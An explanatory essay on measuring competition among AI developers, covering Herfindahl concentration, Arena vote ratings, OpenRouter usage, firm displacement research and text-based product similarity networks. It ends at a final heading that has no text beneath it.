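# Firm displacement and product similarity as indicators of competition among AI developers

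## What would competitive pressure and a narrowing frontier mean among AI developers?

Economists have two established ways of judging how hard the firms in an industry compete. They count how often leading firms lose their place to others, which they call displacement. They also compare what firms sell, because two companies with nearly the same products probably compete for the same customers. Economists developed these methods for ordinary companies, but the same methods might let an outsider tell, from public data alone, whether rivals are pushing the leading AI developers harder than before and whether the frontier is narrowing.

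A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is among the most capable available at the time. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers by any measure, while the status of others, such as Meta, depends on the measure used. These companies mostly sell general-purpose models, meaning models intended for many unrelated uses. Competitive pressure is the extent to which a developer expects to lose customers, revenue or standing to rivals unless it improves its products or lowers its prices. Those expectations appear in forecasts and board papers that outsiders rarely read, so public indicators can only be proxies for them.

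A developer that fears a rival's next release has a reason to cut testing short, though it may not act on it. The number of suppliers also matters to buyers. If thousands of banks and hospitals rent their models from two or three suppliers, an outage or a price rise at one supplier affects many of them at once. Having many suppliers helps less if all the models make the same mistakes, since an applicant whom one automated screener wrongly rejects may then be rejected everywhere. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) connects this worry to research on "algorithmic monoculture", where many decision-makers rely on similar algorithms and their decisions become correlated. These concerns can conflict, because more developers at the frontier would leave buyers less dependent on any one of them but might well make each developer more hurried.

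### Three meanings of "narrowing"

A narrowing frontier could mean concentration, in which fewer developers remain at the top or a few of them hold more of the market. It could also mean crowding, in which the gap in overall performance between the leading model and those behind it has shrunk. Or it could mean similarity, in which developers' capability profiles have become more alike. A capability profile is a developer's pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task, apart from its overall level of performance.

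Market concentration, the leader's margin over its rivals and the similarity of models need not move together. Suppose four developers sell models and one is far ahead. Over a year the weakest closes down, the other two catch up with the leader, and one survivor comes to excel at code, another at prose and the third at long documents. Concentration has risen and more developers are at the frontier, yet their models are less alike than before. Now suppose ten start-ups all adapt the same freely available model and win some customers with it. Concentration falls and similarity rises, but the leader may be as far ahead as before.

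Real data show a split of this kind. Raman and colleagues measured performance on LM Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. The performance gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 per cent between July 2024 and September 2026. Meanwhile, usage spread out across developers, and some developers kept distinct strengths throughout. The narrower gap alone would not have been enough to infer either of these findings.

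### The arithmetic

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. If four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the developer with 40 per cent of the market in this example accounts for more than half of the index.

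The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which sets out when regulators presume a merger to be illegal, treats any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market split equally among firms exceeds that threshold with five firms (2,000) but not with six (1,667). A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index. If the two smallest developers in the example merged, the index would rise by 400, to 3,400.

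Few people have a feel for what 3,000 means, and the effective number of developers is easier to picture. Write the shares as fractions, add up their squares and divide one by the result:

1 / (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3

A market with these four unequal developers is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal developers, so its effective number is 3.3. If the smallest closed and the other three split the market evenly, the effective number would fall to 3.0 and the index would rise to 3,333. The two figures carry the same information because the effective number is 10,000 divided by the index.

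Either figure is only as reliable as the market shares used to calculate it. The Department of Justice calculates shares within a "relevant market", which is hard to define for a general-purpose model because the same buyer may use it for both code and contracts. Where shares are difficult to measure, the guideline allows counting the significant competitors instead. This method is crude, but it may sometimes be less misleading for AI.

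To measure similarity, we can describe each developer by a list of numbers, such as a score for coding and a score for writing, and treat the list as an arrow. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To calculate it, we multiply the matching entries, add the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), score 0.

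The similarity score depends on the proportions between the numbers in each list, not their size. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1, although the second developer is twice as good at both tasks. The score therefore works well for comparing capability profiles but can't detect crowding, because a weak model and a strong one can have the same profile.

The similarity score also depends on where the rating scale starts. Suppose one model scores 1,500 in coding and 1,480 in writing, and another scores the reverse. Their similarity score is 0.9999. Subtracting 1,490 from every entry turns the lists into (10, −10) and (−10, 10), which score −1, the lowest possible score, even though the models haven't changed. LM Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so Raman and colleagues removed each developer's overall strength and each category's general difficulty from the ratings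 and compared what remained.

### Votes on LM Arena

Arena, previously called LM Arena, started in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reported its first week, with nine models and 4,700 votes. The procedure has hardly changed. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, the visitor picks the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking.

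A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Elo system in chess, turns the votes into scores. It gives each model a number, and chooses the numbers so that the differences between them fit the pattern of wins and losses as well as possible. If model A's score is *D* points above model B's, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A 100-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 64 per cent of the time, and a 200-point gap means about 76 per cent. In the 2023 table, the top model led the bottom one by 311 points, a win rate of 86 per cent.

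Gaps at the top are now far smaller. Arena's (2026) snapshot of 22 November draws on 9.2 million votes and covers 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by seven points, so voters would prefer it to the runner-up about 51 times in 100. Their order is uncertain, because another November table from Arena gave the top two scores margins of error of ten and five points.

Arena's voting and testing rules affect what a small gap in scores can prove. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the ranking, and developers can test several unreleased variants anonymously beforehand. A developer can then release whichever variant scored best, and some of that variant's success will be due to luck. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, which should remove some of the inflation.

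The bigger reservation is that the main ranking measures everyday chat. OpenAI's best entry ranked only twenty-third in Arena's November table. Two months earlier, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within a point of the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results. New models came out in between, but much of the difference is probably due to what each ranking measures.

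### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives users and software developers access to hundreds of models from many suppliers, and it publishes how many tokens each model processes. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The count covers both the text a user sends and the text the model returns. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) adds that it includes the reasoning some models produce before answering. A separate chart of developers' market shares counts requests instead of tokens.

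Sources differ on how well these figures represent the whole market. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), call the platform a "representative lens" on the use of language models. But OpenRouter warns on its rankings page that the data describe neither the whole market nor usage on developers' own APIs, the direct connections through which customers' software reaches a model. The warning fits the token counts better. In late 2025 OpenRouter was handling a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, while a16z put the average for OpenAI's API alone at about 8.6 trillion a day in October of that year.

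The users are probably unusual as well. Part of OpenRouter's appeal must be that it makes changing models easy, so leaders probably change faster there than among large companies with a contract and a single supplier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) helps address this problem by using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service alongside OpenRouter's.

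Token counts also don't measure revenue. In the rankings that OpenRouter published in late October 2026, the fourth most used model of the week was a free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash, whose volume had grown more than tenfold in seven days. Prices also vary enormously among paid models. Arena describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as offering solid performance at a hundredth of the price. If two developers process equal numbers of tokens but one charges a hundredth of the other's price, the effective number of developers is 2.0 by tokens and 1.02 by revenue.

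Some of the traffic cannot be interpreted at all. Over the thirty days to late October, the third most used model on OpenRouter was Space Bunny Alpha, which was listed with "stealth" in place of a developer's name, so outsiders could not add its 46.9 trillion tokens to the right company's share. Raman and colleagues also point out that for some requests, automatic routing software picks the model instead of the buyer.

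### Why economists watch leaders fall

The interest in displacement comes from an older idea about growth. In 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that capitalism advances by "creative destruction", in which new products and methods replace old ones and the firms that depended on them. On this view, a firm has more to fear from a rival with a better product than from one with a slightly lower price, and the threat of such a rival alone can push even a secure market leader to keep improving.

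Economists therefore track the displacement rate, the share of leading firms that lose their leading place within a stated period. If two of an industry's ten leaders drop out of the top ten over five years, the five-year rate is 20 per cent. The measure now attracts attention in large part because displacement has declined since about 2000.

A crude equivalent for AI is how long each model remains the most capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Leads have become shorter, which looks like rapid creative destruction, but a new leader displaces a firm only if it comes from a different developer, and o1 is also an OpenAI model.

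## How do economists measure the displacement of leading firms, and what has it shown?

Economists usually calculate the displacement rate from firms' sales, in five steps:

1. Choose an industry definition. US studies mostly use official industry codes, which group businesses at several levels of detail.
2. Rank the firms in each industry by sales in a starting year.
3. Take the top four. These firms are "at risk", meaning that they have a leading place to lose.
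4. Rank the industry again after a fixed interval, usually one year or four, and count the original leaders that are no longer in the top four.
5. Divide that count by the number of firms at risk.

A first ranking of the top four firms in each of 100 industries includes 400 leaders. If 40 of them have left their industry's top four by the second ranking, the displacement rate is 40/400, or 10 per cent.

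A displacement rate is hard to interpret without the period it covers. If 10 per cent of leading firms lost their place every year and none came back, 34 per cent would be gone after four years. A rate of 10 per cent over four years means much slower turnover. If that rate stayed constant, a firm that reached the top four could expect to remain there for about 38 years, compared with about 18 years if the four-year rate were 20 per cent.

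Researchers can also measure how often a lower-ranked firm leaps into the top four. Each place that one firm loses goes to another, so the number of firms entering the top four equals the number leaving, but the rates differ because challengers outnumber leaders. If each industry in the example has 20 smaller firms, 2,000 challengers compete for 40 places and the chance of leaping in is 2 per cent. If half the challengers closed and 40 places still changed hands, that chance would double to 4 per cent, but the leaders' risk of displacement would not change.

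Mergers distort both counts. If the second-largest firm in an industry buys the third-largest, the third disappears from the ranking and the fifth-largest moves up to fourth. This looks like one fall and one leap, even though nobody has made a better product. A merger can also hide a fall, if a leader about to slip to fifth place buys a smaller rival and keeps its rank. The economist Gary Smith (2021) attributes the changing membership of the Fortune 100, the list of America's largest companies by revenue, to mergers and to the economy's shift from manufacturing to services. He calls the idea of nimble start-ups replacing old giants a myth. Ranking firms within industries removes the effect of growing and shrinking sectors, but not the effect of mergers.

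The measured displacement rate also depends on how broadly the industry code is defined. *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), points out that furniture shops and appliance shops share a code at a coarse level of the US system, even though a couch is no substitute for a blender. Under such a code, a blender seller could lose its place among the leading firms because couches sold well. A narrow code can miss competition from outside the industry. If readers abandon newspapers for the internet but the same four publishers remain the largest, the displacement rate for newspapers is zero.

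### Leaders became safer after 2000

The main estimates come from James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, and three co-authors. Their paper *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) found that the displacement rate of leading US firms rose for several decades from 1970 and then fell sharply after 2000. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups their paper with work that draws on the US Census and on Compustat, a database of companies' accounts.

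In a 2022 magazine essay, *How big technology systems are slowing innovation*, Bessen put the chance that a top-four firm drops out within four years at over 20 per cent before the decline and around 10 per cent after it, according to a passage quoted in the business newsletter Enterprise. Kevin Michel, who summarised the full paper for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, wrote that turnover among the top 100 firms followed the same pattern and returned to lows last seen in the 1970s. The late 1990s were therefore a peak, and the decline looks more alarming when the present is compared with that peak than with the 1970s.

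The fall has varied by industry. Bessen (2023), in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, gives a four-year rate for banks of 14.9 per cent in the 1990s and 10.1 per cent in the 2010s, a drop of about a third, while the overall rate halved. Figures for one industry deserve some caution because ten yearly starting points give only 40 leaders to follow, most of them the same firms counted repeatedly. Unless "banks" covers several industry codes, two cases could account for the drop of about five percentage points.

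Other researchers have found the same turning point with different measures. Olmstead-Rumsey (2022), in *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown*, used Compustat data and fairly narrow industry codes to count how often an industry's largest firm changes. About 15 per cent of industries had a new largest firm each year in the late 1990s, compared with about 9 per cent later. These figures are not comparable with Bessen's, since two firms can swap first and second place every year without either leaving the top four. Victor Manuel Bennett found that the persistence of firms' performance was highest in the mid-1980s, declined until around 2000 and then rebounded. Displacement therefore does seem to have fallen since 2000, at least in the United States.

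### Software that leaders build for themselves

In *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000* (2022), Bessen attributes the decline to large firms' heavy investment in software for their own use. A traditional chain store keeps costs down by selling the same goods everywhere, while an independent shop can adapt to local taste but lacks scale. Software lets one firm combine scale with local variety. Walmart's systems, for example, track more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock as demand changes, and adding another product costs little. Bessen calls this competing on complexity. Rivals can rent some components from cloud providers, but they struggle to copy the whole combination of code, data and ways of working. Such systems can also help a challenger displace a leader. Walmart's helped it overtake Sears and Kmart in the 1990s, and later helped it keep its lead.

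The spending figures fit this timing. According to *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*, a Becker's Hospital Review report on Bessen's essay, the top four firms in each industry have increased investment in their own software eightfold since 2000, far more than second-tier firms. Total annual US spending on such software rose from $19 billion in 1985 to more than $240 billion.

Bessen, Denk and colleagues also tested the link statistically with a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its inputs. They included separate stocks of physical capital, software and other intangible assets, and found that leaders with more software kept their places longer than otherwise similar leaders and that challengers leapfrogged them less often. In *Declining Industrial Disruption* (another title for the same research), they conclude that these investments can account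 for most of the decline in displacement.

The authors reject several rival explanations because the timing does not fit. If mergers, economies of scale or lobbying had made leading firms harder to displace, the gap between top and second-tier firms on those measures should have widened around 2000, and it did not. Michel reports that acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and then held steady at about 0.6 per year. The role of research and development (R&D) is less clear. The authors' summary lists it among the explanations that fail the timing test, while Michel says that leaders' R&D, together with software, accounts for much of the decline in displacement.

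Investing in software may protect leading firms from displacement, but secure firms may also invest more in software, since a leader that expects to keep its place for another decade has more reason to build an expensive logistics system. Bessen and colleagues write only that the relationship appears to be causal. Their theory also mainly concerns firms such as retailers, banks and manufacturers, so it might not apply to AI developers, which sell software. The $240 billion figure and Bessen's estimate that software-intensive industries bring in 71 per cent of revenue both exclude companies whose product is software.

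Bessen and colleagues found that higher markups are associated with more displacement, even though economists often treat high markups as a sign of weak competition. A markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. They interpret markups as reflecting competition over price, and displacement as reflecting competition over technology. High margins also make a market more attractive to challengers. Neither a price war nor stable prices are therefore enough, on their own, to show whether leaders are likely to lose their places.

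### Challengers who stop trying

Olmstead-Rumsey argues that smaller firms' inventions have become less valuable, which has made it harder for them to overtake the leaders. She uses data on 1.3 million patents that the US granted to about 5,700 listed companies between 1980 and 2017. For each patent, she uses an estimate of its dollar value based on how the company's share price moved around the approval date. She then calculates that value as a percentage of the total value of the firm's earlier patents.

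Here are her averages for the two periods that she compares. "Followers" are all listed firms other than the largest in their industry.

| | 1994–2003 | 2004–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Industries with a new sales leader each year | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| Largest firm's share of industry sales | 43.2% | 48.1% |
| Annual productivity growth | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Value added by a new patent, followers | 24.9% | 12.2% |
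| Value added by a new patent, leaders | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| Business R&D as a share of GDP | 1.80% | 1.89% |

The averages understate the rise in leaders' share of sales, from around 40 per cent in the 1990s to over 50 per cent in 2017.

The patent measure divides by a stock that builds up over time, so a firm's measured quality could fall simply because the firm is ageing. Olmstead-Rumsey checked this by looking only at firms that had been listed for at least 20 years, and the pattern remained. It also remained when she replaced share prices with citations, which makes the dot-com bubble an unlikely cause. She suspects that the wave of inventions made possible by computing had mostly ended. *When the disrupters lose their drive* (Horwich, 2022) relays her example of Amazon, which in 1998 began patenting ways to recommend products to online shoppers, whereas a retailer that patents a refinement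 to the shopping cart today gains much less.

To work out the effects of this decline, she built a model in which two main firms compete in each industry. Each firm chooses how much to spend on R&D, and firms that spend more innovate more often. The size of each improvement is random, so a firm that is behind can sometimes catch or overtake the leader in one large leap. One parameter controls how rare these leaps are. When she fitted the model to the data for each period, the estimates implied that large leaps had become much rarer.

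In the model, laggards then have less chance of taking the lead, so they cut their R&D from 6.5 per cent of sales to 0.6 per cent when nothing else changes. A leader with a given lead can expect to benefit from any improvement for longer, so it innovates somewhat more often. The gap widens and the leader's market share grows. Productivity growth slows because laggards, who used to make the big improvements, have largely stopped trying to innovate.

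This reaction matters more than one might expect from the fall in patent quality. If firms had kept innovating as often as in the 1990s, rarer leaps would have left rivals closer together, because neither would have pulled away as often. Displacement could then have fallen even as the leading firms competed more closely.

On its own, the change in the leap parameter reproduces 89 per cent of the fall in leadership turnover, 116 per cent of the rise in concentration and 145 per cent of the productivity slowdown. Figures above 100 mean that other changes must have partly offset its effect. Those changes must have had a large effect on R&D, which falls from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent of GDP in the model when only the leap parameter changes, but actually rose slightly. Olmstead-Rumsey gets much closer by also letting R&D become cheaper and firms more patient, but R&D still falls in her fitted model,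 to 1.58 per cent.

Leaders' and followers' patents both lost roughly half their value, and the followers' advantage shrank from about 15 percentage points to 7. That change is enough to produce the model's results, but it looks more like a general decline in the value of new patents than a problem specific to small firms.

Another experiment in the paper supports the odd finding about markups. Olmstead-Rumsey made the two firms' products less interchangeable, which raised the average markup from 23 to 33 per cent. Leadership turnover also rose, from 13.9 to 14.9 per cent of industries a year, because laggards had more to gain from taking the lead. Making the products closer substitutes lowered markups, slightly reduced turnover and slowed growth. At least in this model, leaders whose rivals sell very similar products face more pressure on price but are less likely to lose the lead.

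### Does less displacement mean less innovation?

Firms can innovate without overtaking anyone. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2016) used records of US private businesses from 1983 to 2013 to estimate the sources of productivity growth. Most growth appeared to come from existing firms, and firms' improvements to their own products appeared to matter more than creative destruction. If so, the displacement rate reflects only a minority of innovation. A leader that keeps its place by improving every year also looks the same in displacement data as one that has stopped improving.

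ITIF makes a version of this argument in its reply to the Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), which draws on work by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates on the slowing spread of knowledge from leaders to followers. ITIF accepts that followers now replace top firms less often, but says this is because the top firms are more innovative, partly because they invest in software and R&D. Bessen also holds that leaders stay on top by offering better products, but he thinks good ideas from smaller firms fail to spread. ITIF argues that laggards still have reasons to innovate, including the hope of being bought by a leader, and cites a study of 60,000 Spanish firms in which laggards invested more in new technology to catch up.

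ITIF also notes that corporate R&D has risen as a share of GDP, but R&D measures what firms put in, and in Olmstead-Rumsey's data the value of the resulting patents fell while spending rose. ITIF further argues that concentration has barely changed under the most detailed industry codes, with the four largest firms' average share going from 34.3 per cent in 2002 to 35.3 per cent in 2017. This is a fair criticism of claims about concentration but has little bearing on displacement, because the top four firms' share of a market could stay at 35 per cent even if newcomers replaced all four.

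A better objection is that the fall in displacement is measured from a peak. ITIF criticises a study of inventors for using 2000 as its base year, when the dot-com bubble burst and many young firms were about to fail. Displacement peaked at about the same time, so some of its fall since then was probably a return to normal. The bubble can't explain the whole fall, because leading firms were still displaced unusually rarely in the 2010s.

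As more direct evidence of a loss, Bessen reports that after 2000, firms grew only half as fast as equally productive firms had in the 1980s and 1990s. If productive firms grow more slowly, their better methods reach less of the economy, which lowers overall productivity even if leaders keep inventing. However, Olmstead-Rumsey cites contrary evidence from David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, who found that since the late 1990s the economy has become better at allocating resources among firms, while firms' own improvements have contributed very little to productivity growth.

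Whether leading firms are safe because they have market power may depend on the period. In *From Good to Bad Concentration?*, Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019) find that concentration went with tougher price competition and more productive leaders in the 1990s, but with weaker competition and higher barriers to entry after 2000.

Albrecht and Decker (2025), in *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries*, are more sceptical that market power made the economy less dynamic. If it had, they reasoned, dynamism should have fallen most in the industries where markups rose most. They compared changes from the 1980s to the late 2010s, using several measures of markups and three of dynamism: the share of jobs at new firms, the share at fast-growing firms, and the rate at which jobs move between businesses beyond what overall growth or decline requires. They found no consistent negative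 relationship and sometimes found a positive one. The rise in markups and the fall in dynamism had occurred mostly in different industries.

This result is evidence against theories in which markups rise as laggards fall behind, including Olmstead-Rumsey's. It is not decisive, because Albrecht and Decker did not measure displacement among top firms. It is consistent with Bessen's finding that markups and displacement tend to go together. On balance, the displacement rate is decent evidence of how exposed leaders are to challengers. It is much weaker evidence of how fast an industry is innovating, so claims about the pace of innovation need a separate measure of new products or productivity.

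### The parallel dispute over disruptive patents

Other researchers measure disruption through citations. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. They used the CD index, which runs from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive). The idea is that a disruptive patent makes its predecessors obsolete, so later inventors cite it without citing the older work it built on.

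Suppose ten later patents cite a new patent, its predecessors, or both. Five cite only the new patent, two cite both, and three cite only the predecessors. The index is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. If the predecessors are deleted from the database, the two patents that cited both seem to cite only the new one, the three others are no longer counted, and the index becomes 7/7, or 1.

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, showed that the *Nature* paper contained this error on a large scale, because it left out all citations to patents published before 1976. One patent from 1980 cites 13 earlier patents, all from 1958 to 1974, but was recorded as citing none. The omission made older patents look far more disruptive than they were. With the missing citations restored, the average index fell from 0.09 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010, rather than from 0.39 to 0.05,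 so the omission explains 88 per cent of the reported decline. Macher and colleagues call the remaining decline marginal, which is reasonable on a scale from −1 to 1, but the index still fell by more than 40 per cent from its corrected 1980 value. After also correcting for citations to patent applications, they found that the number of highly disruptive patents had increased, especially since 2008.

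A 2026 inventory lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Its five authors include all three from the *Nature* paper. Wu and colleagues argue that so much agreement across data sources and methods is unlikely to be an artefact. The agreement is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because many of the studies apply similar indices to the same few databases and could share the same faults. The inventory also draws its studies from works that cite four articles on the citation method, including the *Nature* paper. Some of the studies do not rely on citations, however. One uses the text of US patents and finds that their average disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010, a result that missing citations cannot explain.

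The inventory lists Bessen and colleagues' displacement rates among the non-citation evidence, but they measure a different kind of disruption from the CD index. If the market leader owns a patent that makes earlier technology obsolete, the CD index rises but no firm is displaced. A firm can also be displaced by a rival that has cheaper distribution and no new technology. Even within one field, the choice of what to measure can change the answer. The inventory lists one study in which AI research papers became more disruptive after 2014, and another in which AI patents became less disruptive over two decades.

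## How does a product similarity network identify a firm's rivals?

A product similarity network links two firms when the similarity score of their product descriptions is high enough, so a firm's rivals are the firms that describe their products in much the same words. The network is an alternative to official industry codes, which researchers usually use to decide which firms compete with each other. Displacement rates and concentration indices both depend on that decision. Hoberg and Phillips (2016), in *Text-Based Network Industries and Endogenous Product Differentiation*, built the version that most economists now use.

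US industry codes group businesses mainly by how they make things, whereas customers care about what they can buy. *Using Computational Linguistics to Identify Competitors and Competitive Interactions* (Phillips, 2022) gives the example of three companies that all make films. Disney was classified under business services, Pixar under motion pictures and Marvel under miscellaneous investing. When Disney bought Pixar, the codes therefore made the deal look like a merger between unrelated businesses.

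The codes also change slowly. In the late 1990s hundreds of new internet firms were classified as "business services", and by 1997 one code within that category covered more than 600 listed companies, from video-game publishers to suppliers of hospital software. Grouping firms by code also implies that all firms with the same code are equally similar and that firms with different codes are unrelated. Newspapers and radio stations have different codes, but Hoberg and Phillips found that their descriptions are very similar, probably because both sell advertising.

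### From annual reports to a list of rivals

The network is built from 10-Ks, the annual reports that companies listed on US stock exchanges must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each report has a section describing the company's main products, which the law requires to be accurate and current. Hoberg and Phillips analysed 50,673 of these reports, covering 1997 to 2008.

The method keeps only the nouns and proper nouns from each product description, then drops the names of countries, US states and large cities, along with any word that appears in more than a quarter of all descriptions. This leaves a typical firm with about 200 different words. Dropping place names stops two firms from looking alike merely because both operate in Texas. But it also means that two electricity suppliers a thousand miles apart can look like close rivals even if they share no customers.

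Each firm then becomes a long list of ones and zeros, with an entry for every word that any firm uses (61,146 words in 1996). The entry is 1 if the firm uses the word at all and 0 if it doesn't. For two lists of this kind, the cosine formula for the similarity score comes down to

similarity = words in common / √(words used by A × words used by B)

Two firms whose descriptions use 200 words each and share 50 of them have a similarity score of 50/200, or 0.25. Dividing by the number of words keeps a firm with a long description from looking similar to every other firm.

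Hoberg and Phillips count two firms as rivals if their similarity score is above 0.2132, so two firms that use 200 words each must share at least 43. They chose this cut-off to allow a fair comparison with the older US system, the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), not because competition changes at that score. It makes 2.05 per cent of all possible pairs rivals, the same fraction as under three-digit SIC codes. With 5,000 listed firms, the average firm has about 100 rivals, probably far more than its managers would name.

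They also subtract each firm's median score with all other firms, because a firm should have almost nothing in common with most of the economy. They then remove pairs in which one firm's industry is a significant supplier to the other's, since a steelmaker and a carmaker may share vocabulary without competing. This removes only 4 per cent of pairs.

Hoberg and Phillips repeat the calculation every year, so a firm's set of rivals can change. In 1997 CACI International was a database company with 60 rivals, and words such as "client" and "server" were common in their descriptions. By 2008 it had 18 rivals, and the common words were "defense", "military" and "mission". The *Hoberg and Phillips Data Library* publishes the yearly scores for 1989 to 2021.

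### Three firms, three markets

Here is a miniature economy with invented firms and very short descriptions.

| Firm | Words in its description | Annual sales |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment group | film, cartoon, toy, doll | $50 million |
| Film studio | film, cartoon, camera, script | $30 million |
| Toymaker | toy, doll, puzzle, plastic | $20 million |

The entertainment group shares two words with the film studio, so their score is 2/√(4 × 4), or 0.5. Its score with the toymaker is also 0.5. The studio and the toymaker have no words in common and score 0. The group therefore has two rivals, and the group is the only rival of each of the other firms.

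Rivalry in this network is not transitive, meaning that A can rival B and B can rival C without A rivalling C. Industry codes don't allow this, because two firms that share a code with a third also share it with each other. Hoberg and Phillips describe a firm that is 25 per cent similar to one company and 27 per cent similar to another, while those two companies are only 17 per cent similar to each other, which is below the cut-off and too low to count as rivals.

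One measure economists derive from the network is total similarity, the sum of a firm's similarity scores with every other firm. It shows how crowded the firm's part of the market is. Total similarity is 1.0 for the entertainment group and 0.5 for each of the others.

Concentration can also differ from firm to firm, because each firm has its own set of rivals. The group competes with both other firms, so the concentration index for its market is 3,800. The studio competes only with the group, so its index is 5,313. The toymaker's index is 5,918. A single industry code covering all three firms would have given each an index of 3,800.

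Product market fluidity measures how much rivals are changing the wording of their descriptions, giving weight only to words the firm itself uses. Suppose the film studio starts selling merchandise and adds "toy" and "doll" to next year's description. Its similarity score with the toymaker rises from 0 to 2/√(6 × 4), or 0.41, so the toymaker has a new rival even though its own description hasn't changed. The toymaker's fluidity is high that year because it uses both new words. If the studio had added "costume" and "wig" instead, the toymaker's fluidity would have been zero. A firm with many similar rivals can have high total similarity but low fluidity if those rivals' descriptions change little.

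Fluidity may be the closest of these measures to competitive pressure, which concerns what firms expect to happen. Hoberg, Phillips and Prabhala (2014), in *Product Market Threats, Payouts, and Financial Flexibility*, found that firms facing higher fluidity paid out less to shareholders and held more cash, especially if they had limited access to financial markets. When rivals start changing their products, managers seem to hold back cash to prepare for tougher competition.

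### Checks against managers and markets

A network built from words could easily link firms that do not consider each other competitors. Hoberg and Phillips therefore checked whether managers mentioned "high competition", or a synonym such as "fierce competition", in a different part of the annual report, where they discuss the firm's performance. Across 41,823 annual reports, managers of firms with higher total similarity were considerably more likely to mention it, although similarity accounted for only a small part of the differences between firms.

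Similarity to firms in the nearest 2 per cent of pairs had the strongest effect on whether managers mentioned competition. Similarity to firms in the next 3 per cent also made managers more likely to mention it, perhaps because those firms could enter the market, but similarity to more distant firms did not. The cut-off of 2.05 per cent therefore probably leaves out some firms that managers worry about.

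Another test used Capital IQ, a financial database that records which companies each firm names as its competitors. The network identified 52.5 per cent of those rivals, a modest improvement on the 47.1 per cent identified by SIC codes. Both figures may be slightly too low, because the lists of competitors dated from 2011 and the descriptions and codes from 2008.

The result also depended on which words were included. When Hoberg and Phillips kept every word, the network identified only 40.9 per cent of named rivals and did worse than the codes. When they dropped nouns that appeared in more than 10 per cent of descriptions, instead of 25 per cent, it identified 62.0 per cent of them.

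The network sometimes identifies companies as rivals when few of their products are substitutes. In the late 1990s, Amazon's 87 rivals in the network included Yahoo and Netscape, and the most common words in the group were "internet", "functionality" and "copyright". Netscape made a web browser, so it was not an alternative to Amazon for someone buying a novel. The companies did have similar technology and legal worries, and one might have entered another's business.

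Hoberg and Phillips also checked whether product similarity changed as expected after large shocks. US military spending rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and total similarity increased among firms that described themselves with the words "military", "defense" and "intelligence". The share of these firms that used the word "surveillance" rose from 22.5 per cent in 2000 to 47.2 per cent in 2002. After the dot-com crash, software firms had fewer rivals and became less similar. Firms seem to move into a market when demand grows and away from it when demand shrinks. But some may only have adopted fashionable words to please investors, which would raise similarity without changing any product.

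Over longer periods, firms appear to spend money to make their products less similar to their rivals'. Firms in industries that spent on R&D or advertising later became less similar to others and more profitable. When Hoberg and Phillips compared firms with their own rivals, R&D predicted a later fall in the number of rivals, but having an advertising budget did not. In their example of online education, average advertising in the group of firms around the University of Phoenix's owner rose from 1.3 to 5.8 per cent of sales between 1997 and 2008, while average total similarity fell from 102 to 54. These are associations, and a firm that already has a distinctive product may have more reason to advertise it.

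The network also has limitations. Private companies do not file 10-Ks, so most start-ups are missing, although Hoberg and Phillips suggest the method would work on companies' websites. A large company gets one description for everything it sells, and Phillips reports that the average firm's range of related business areas grew by 71 per cent between 1989 and 2017. Firms also write the descriptions themselves. Hoberg and Phillips warn that regulators should be wary of using the scores, because firms could change their wording if they knew a merger decision depended on it.

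### From similarity to substitution

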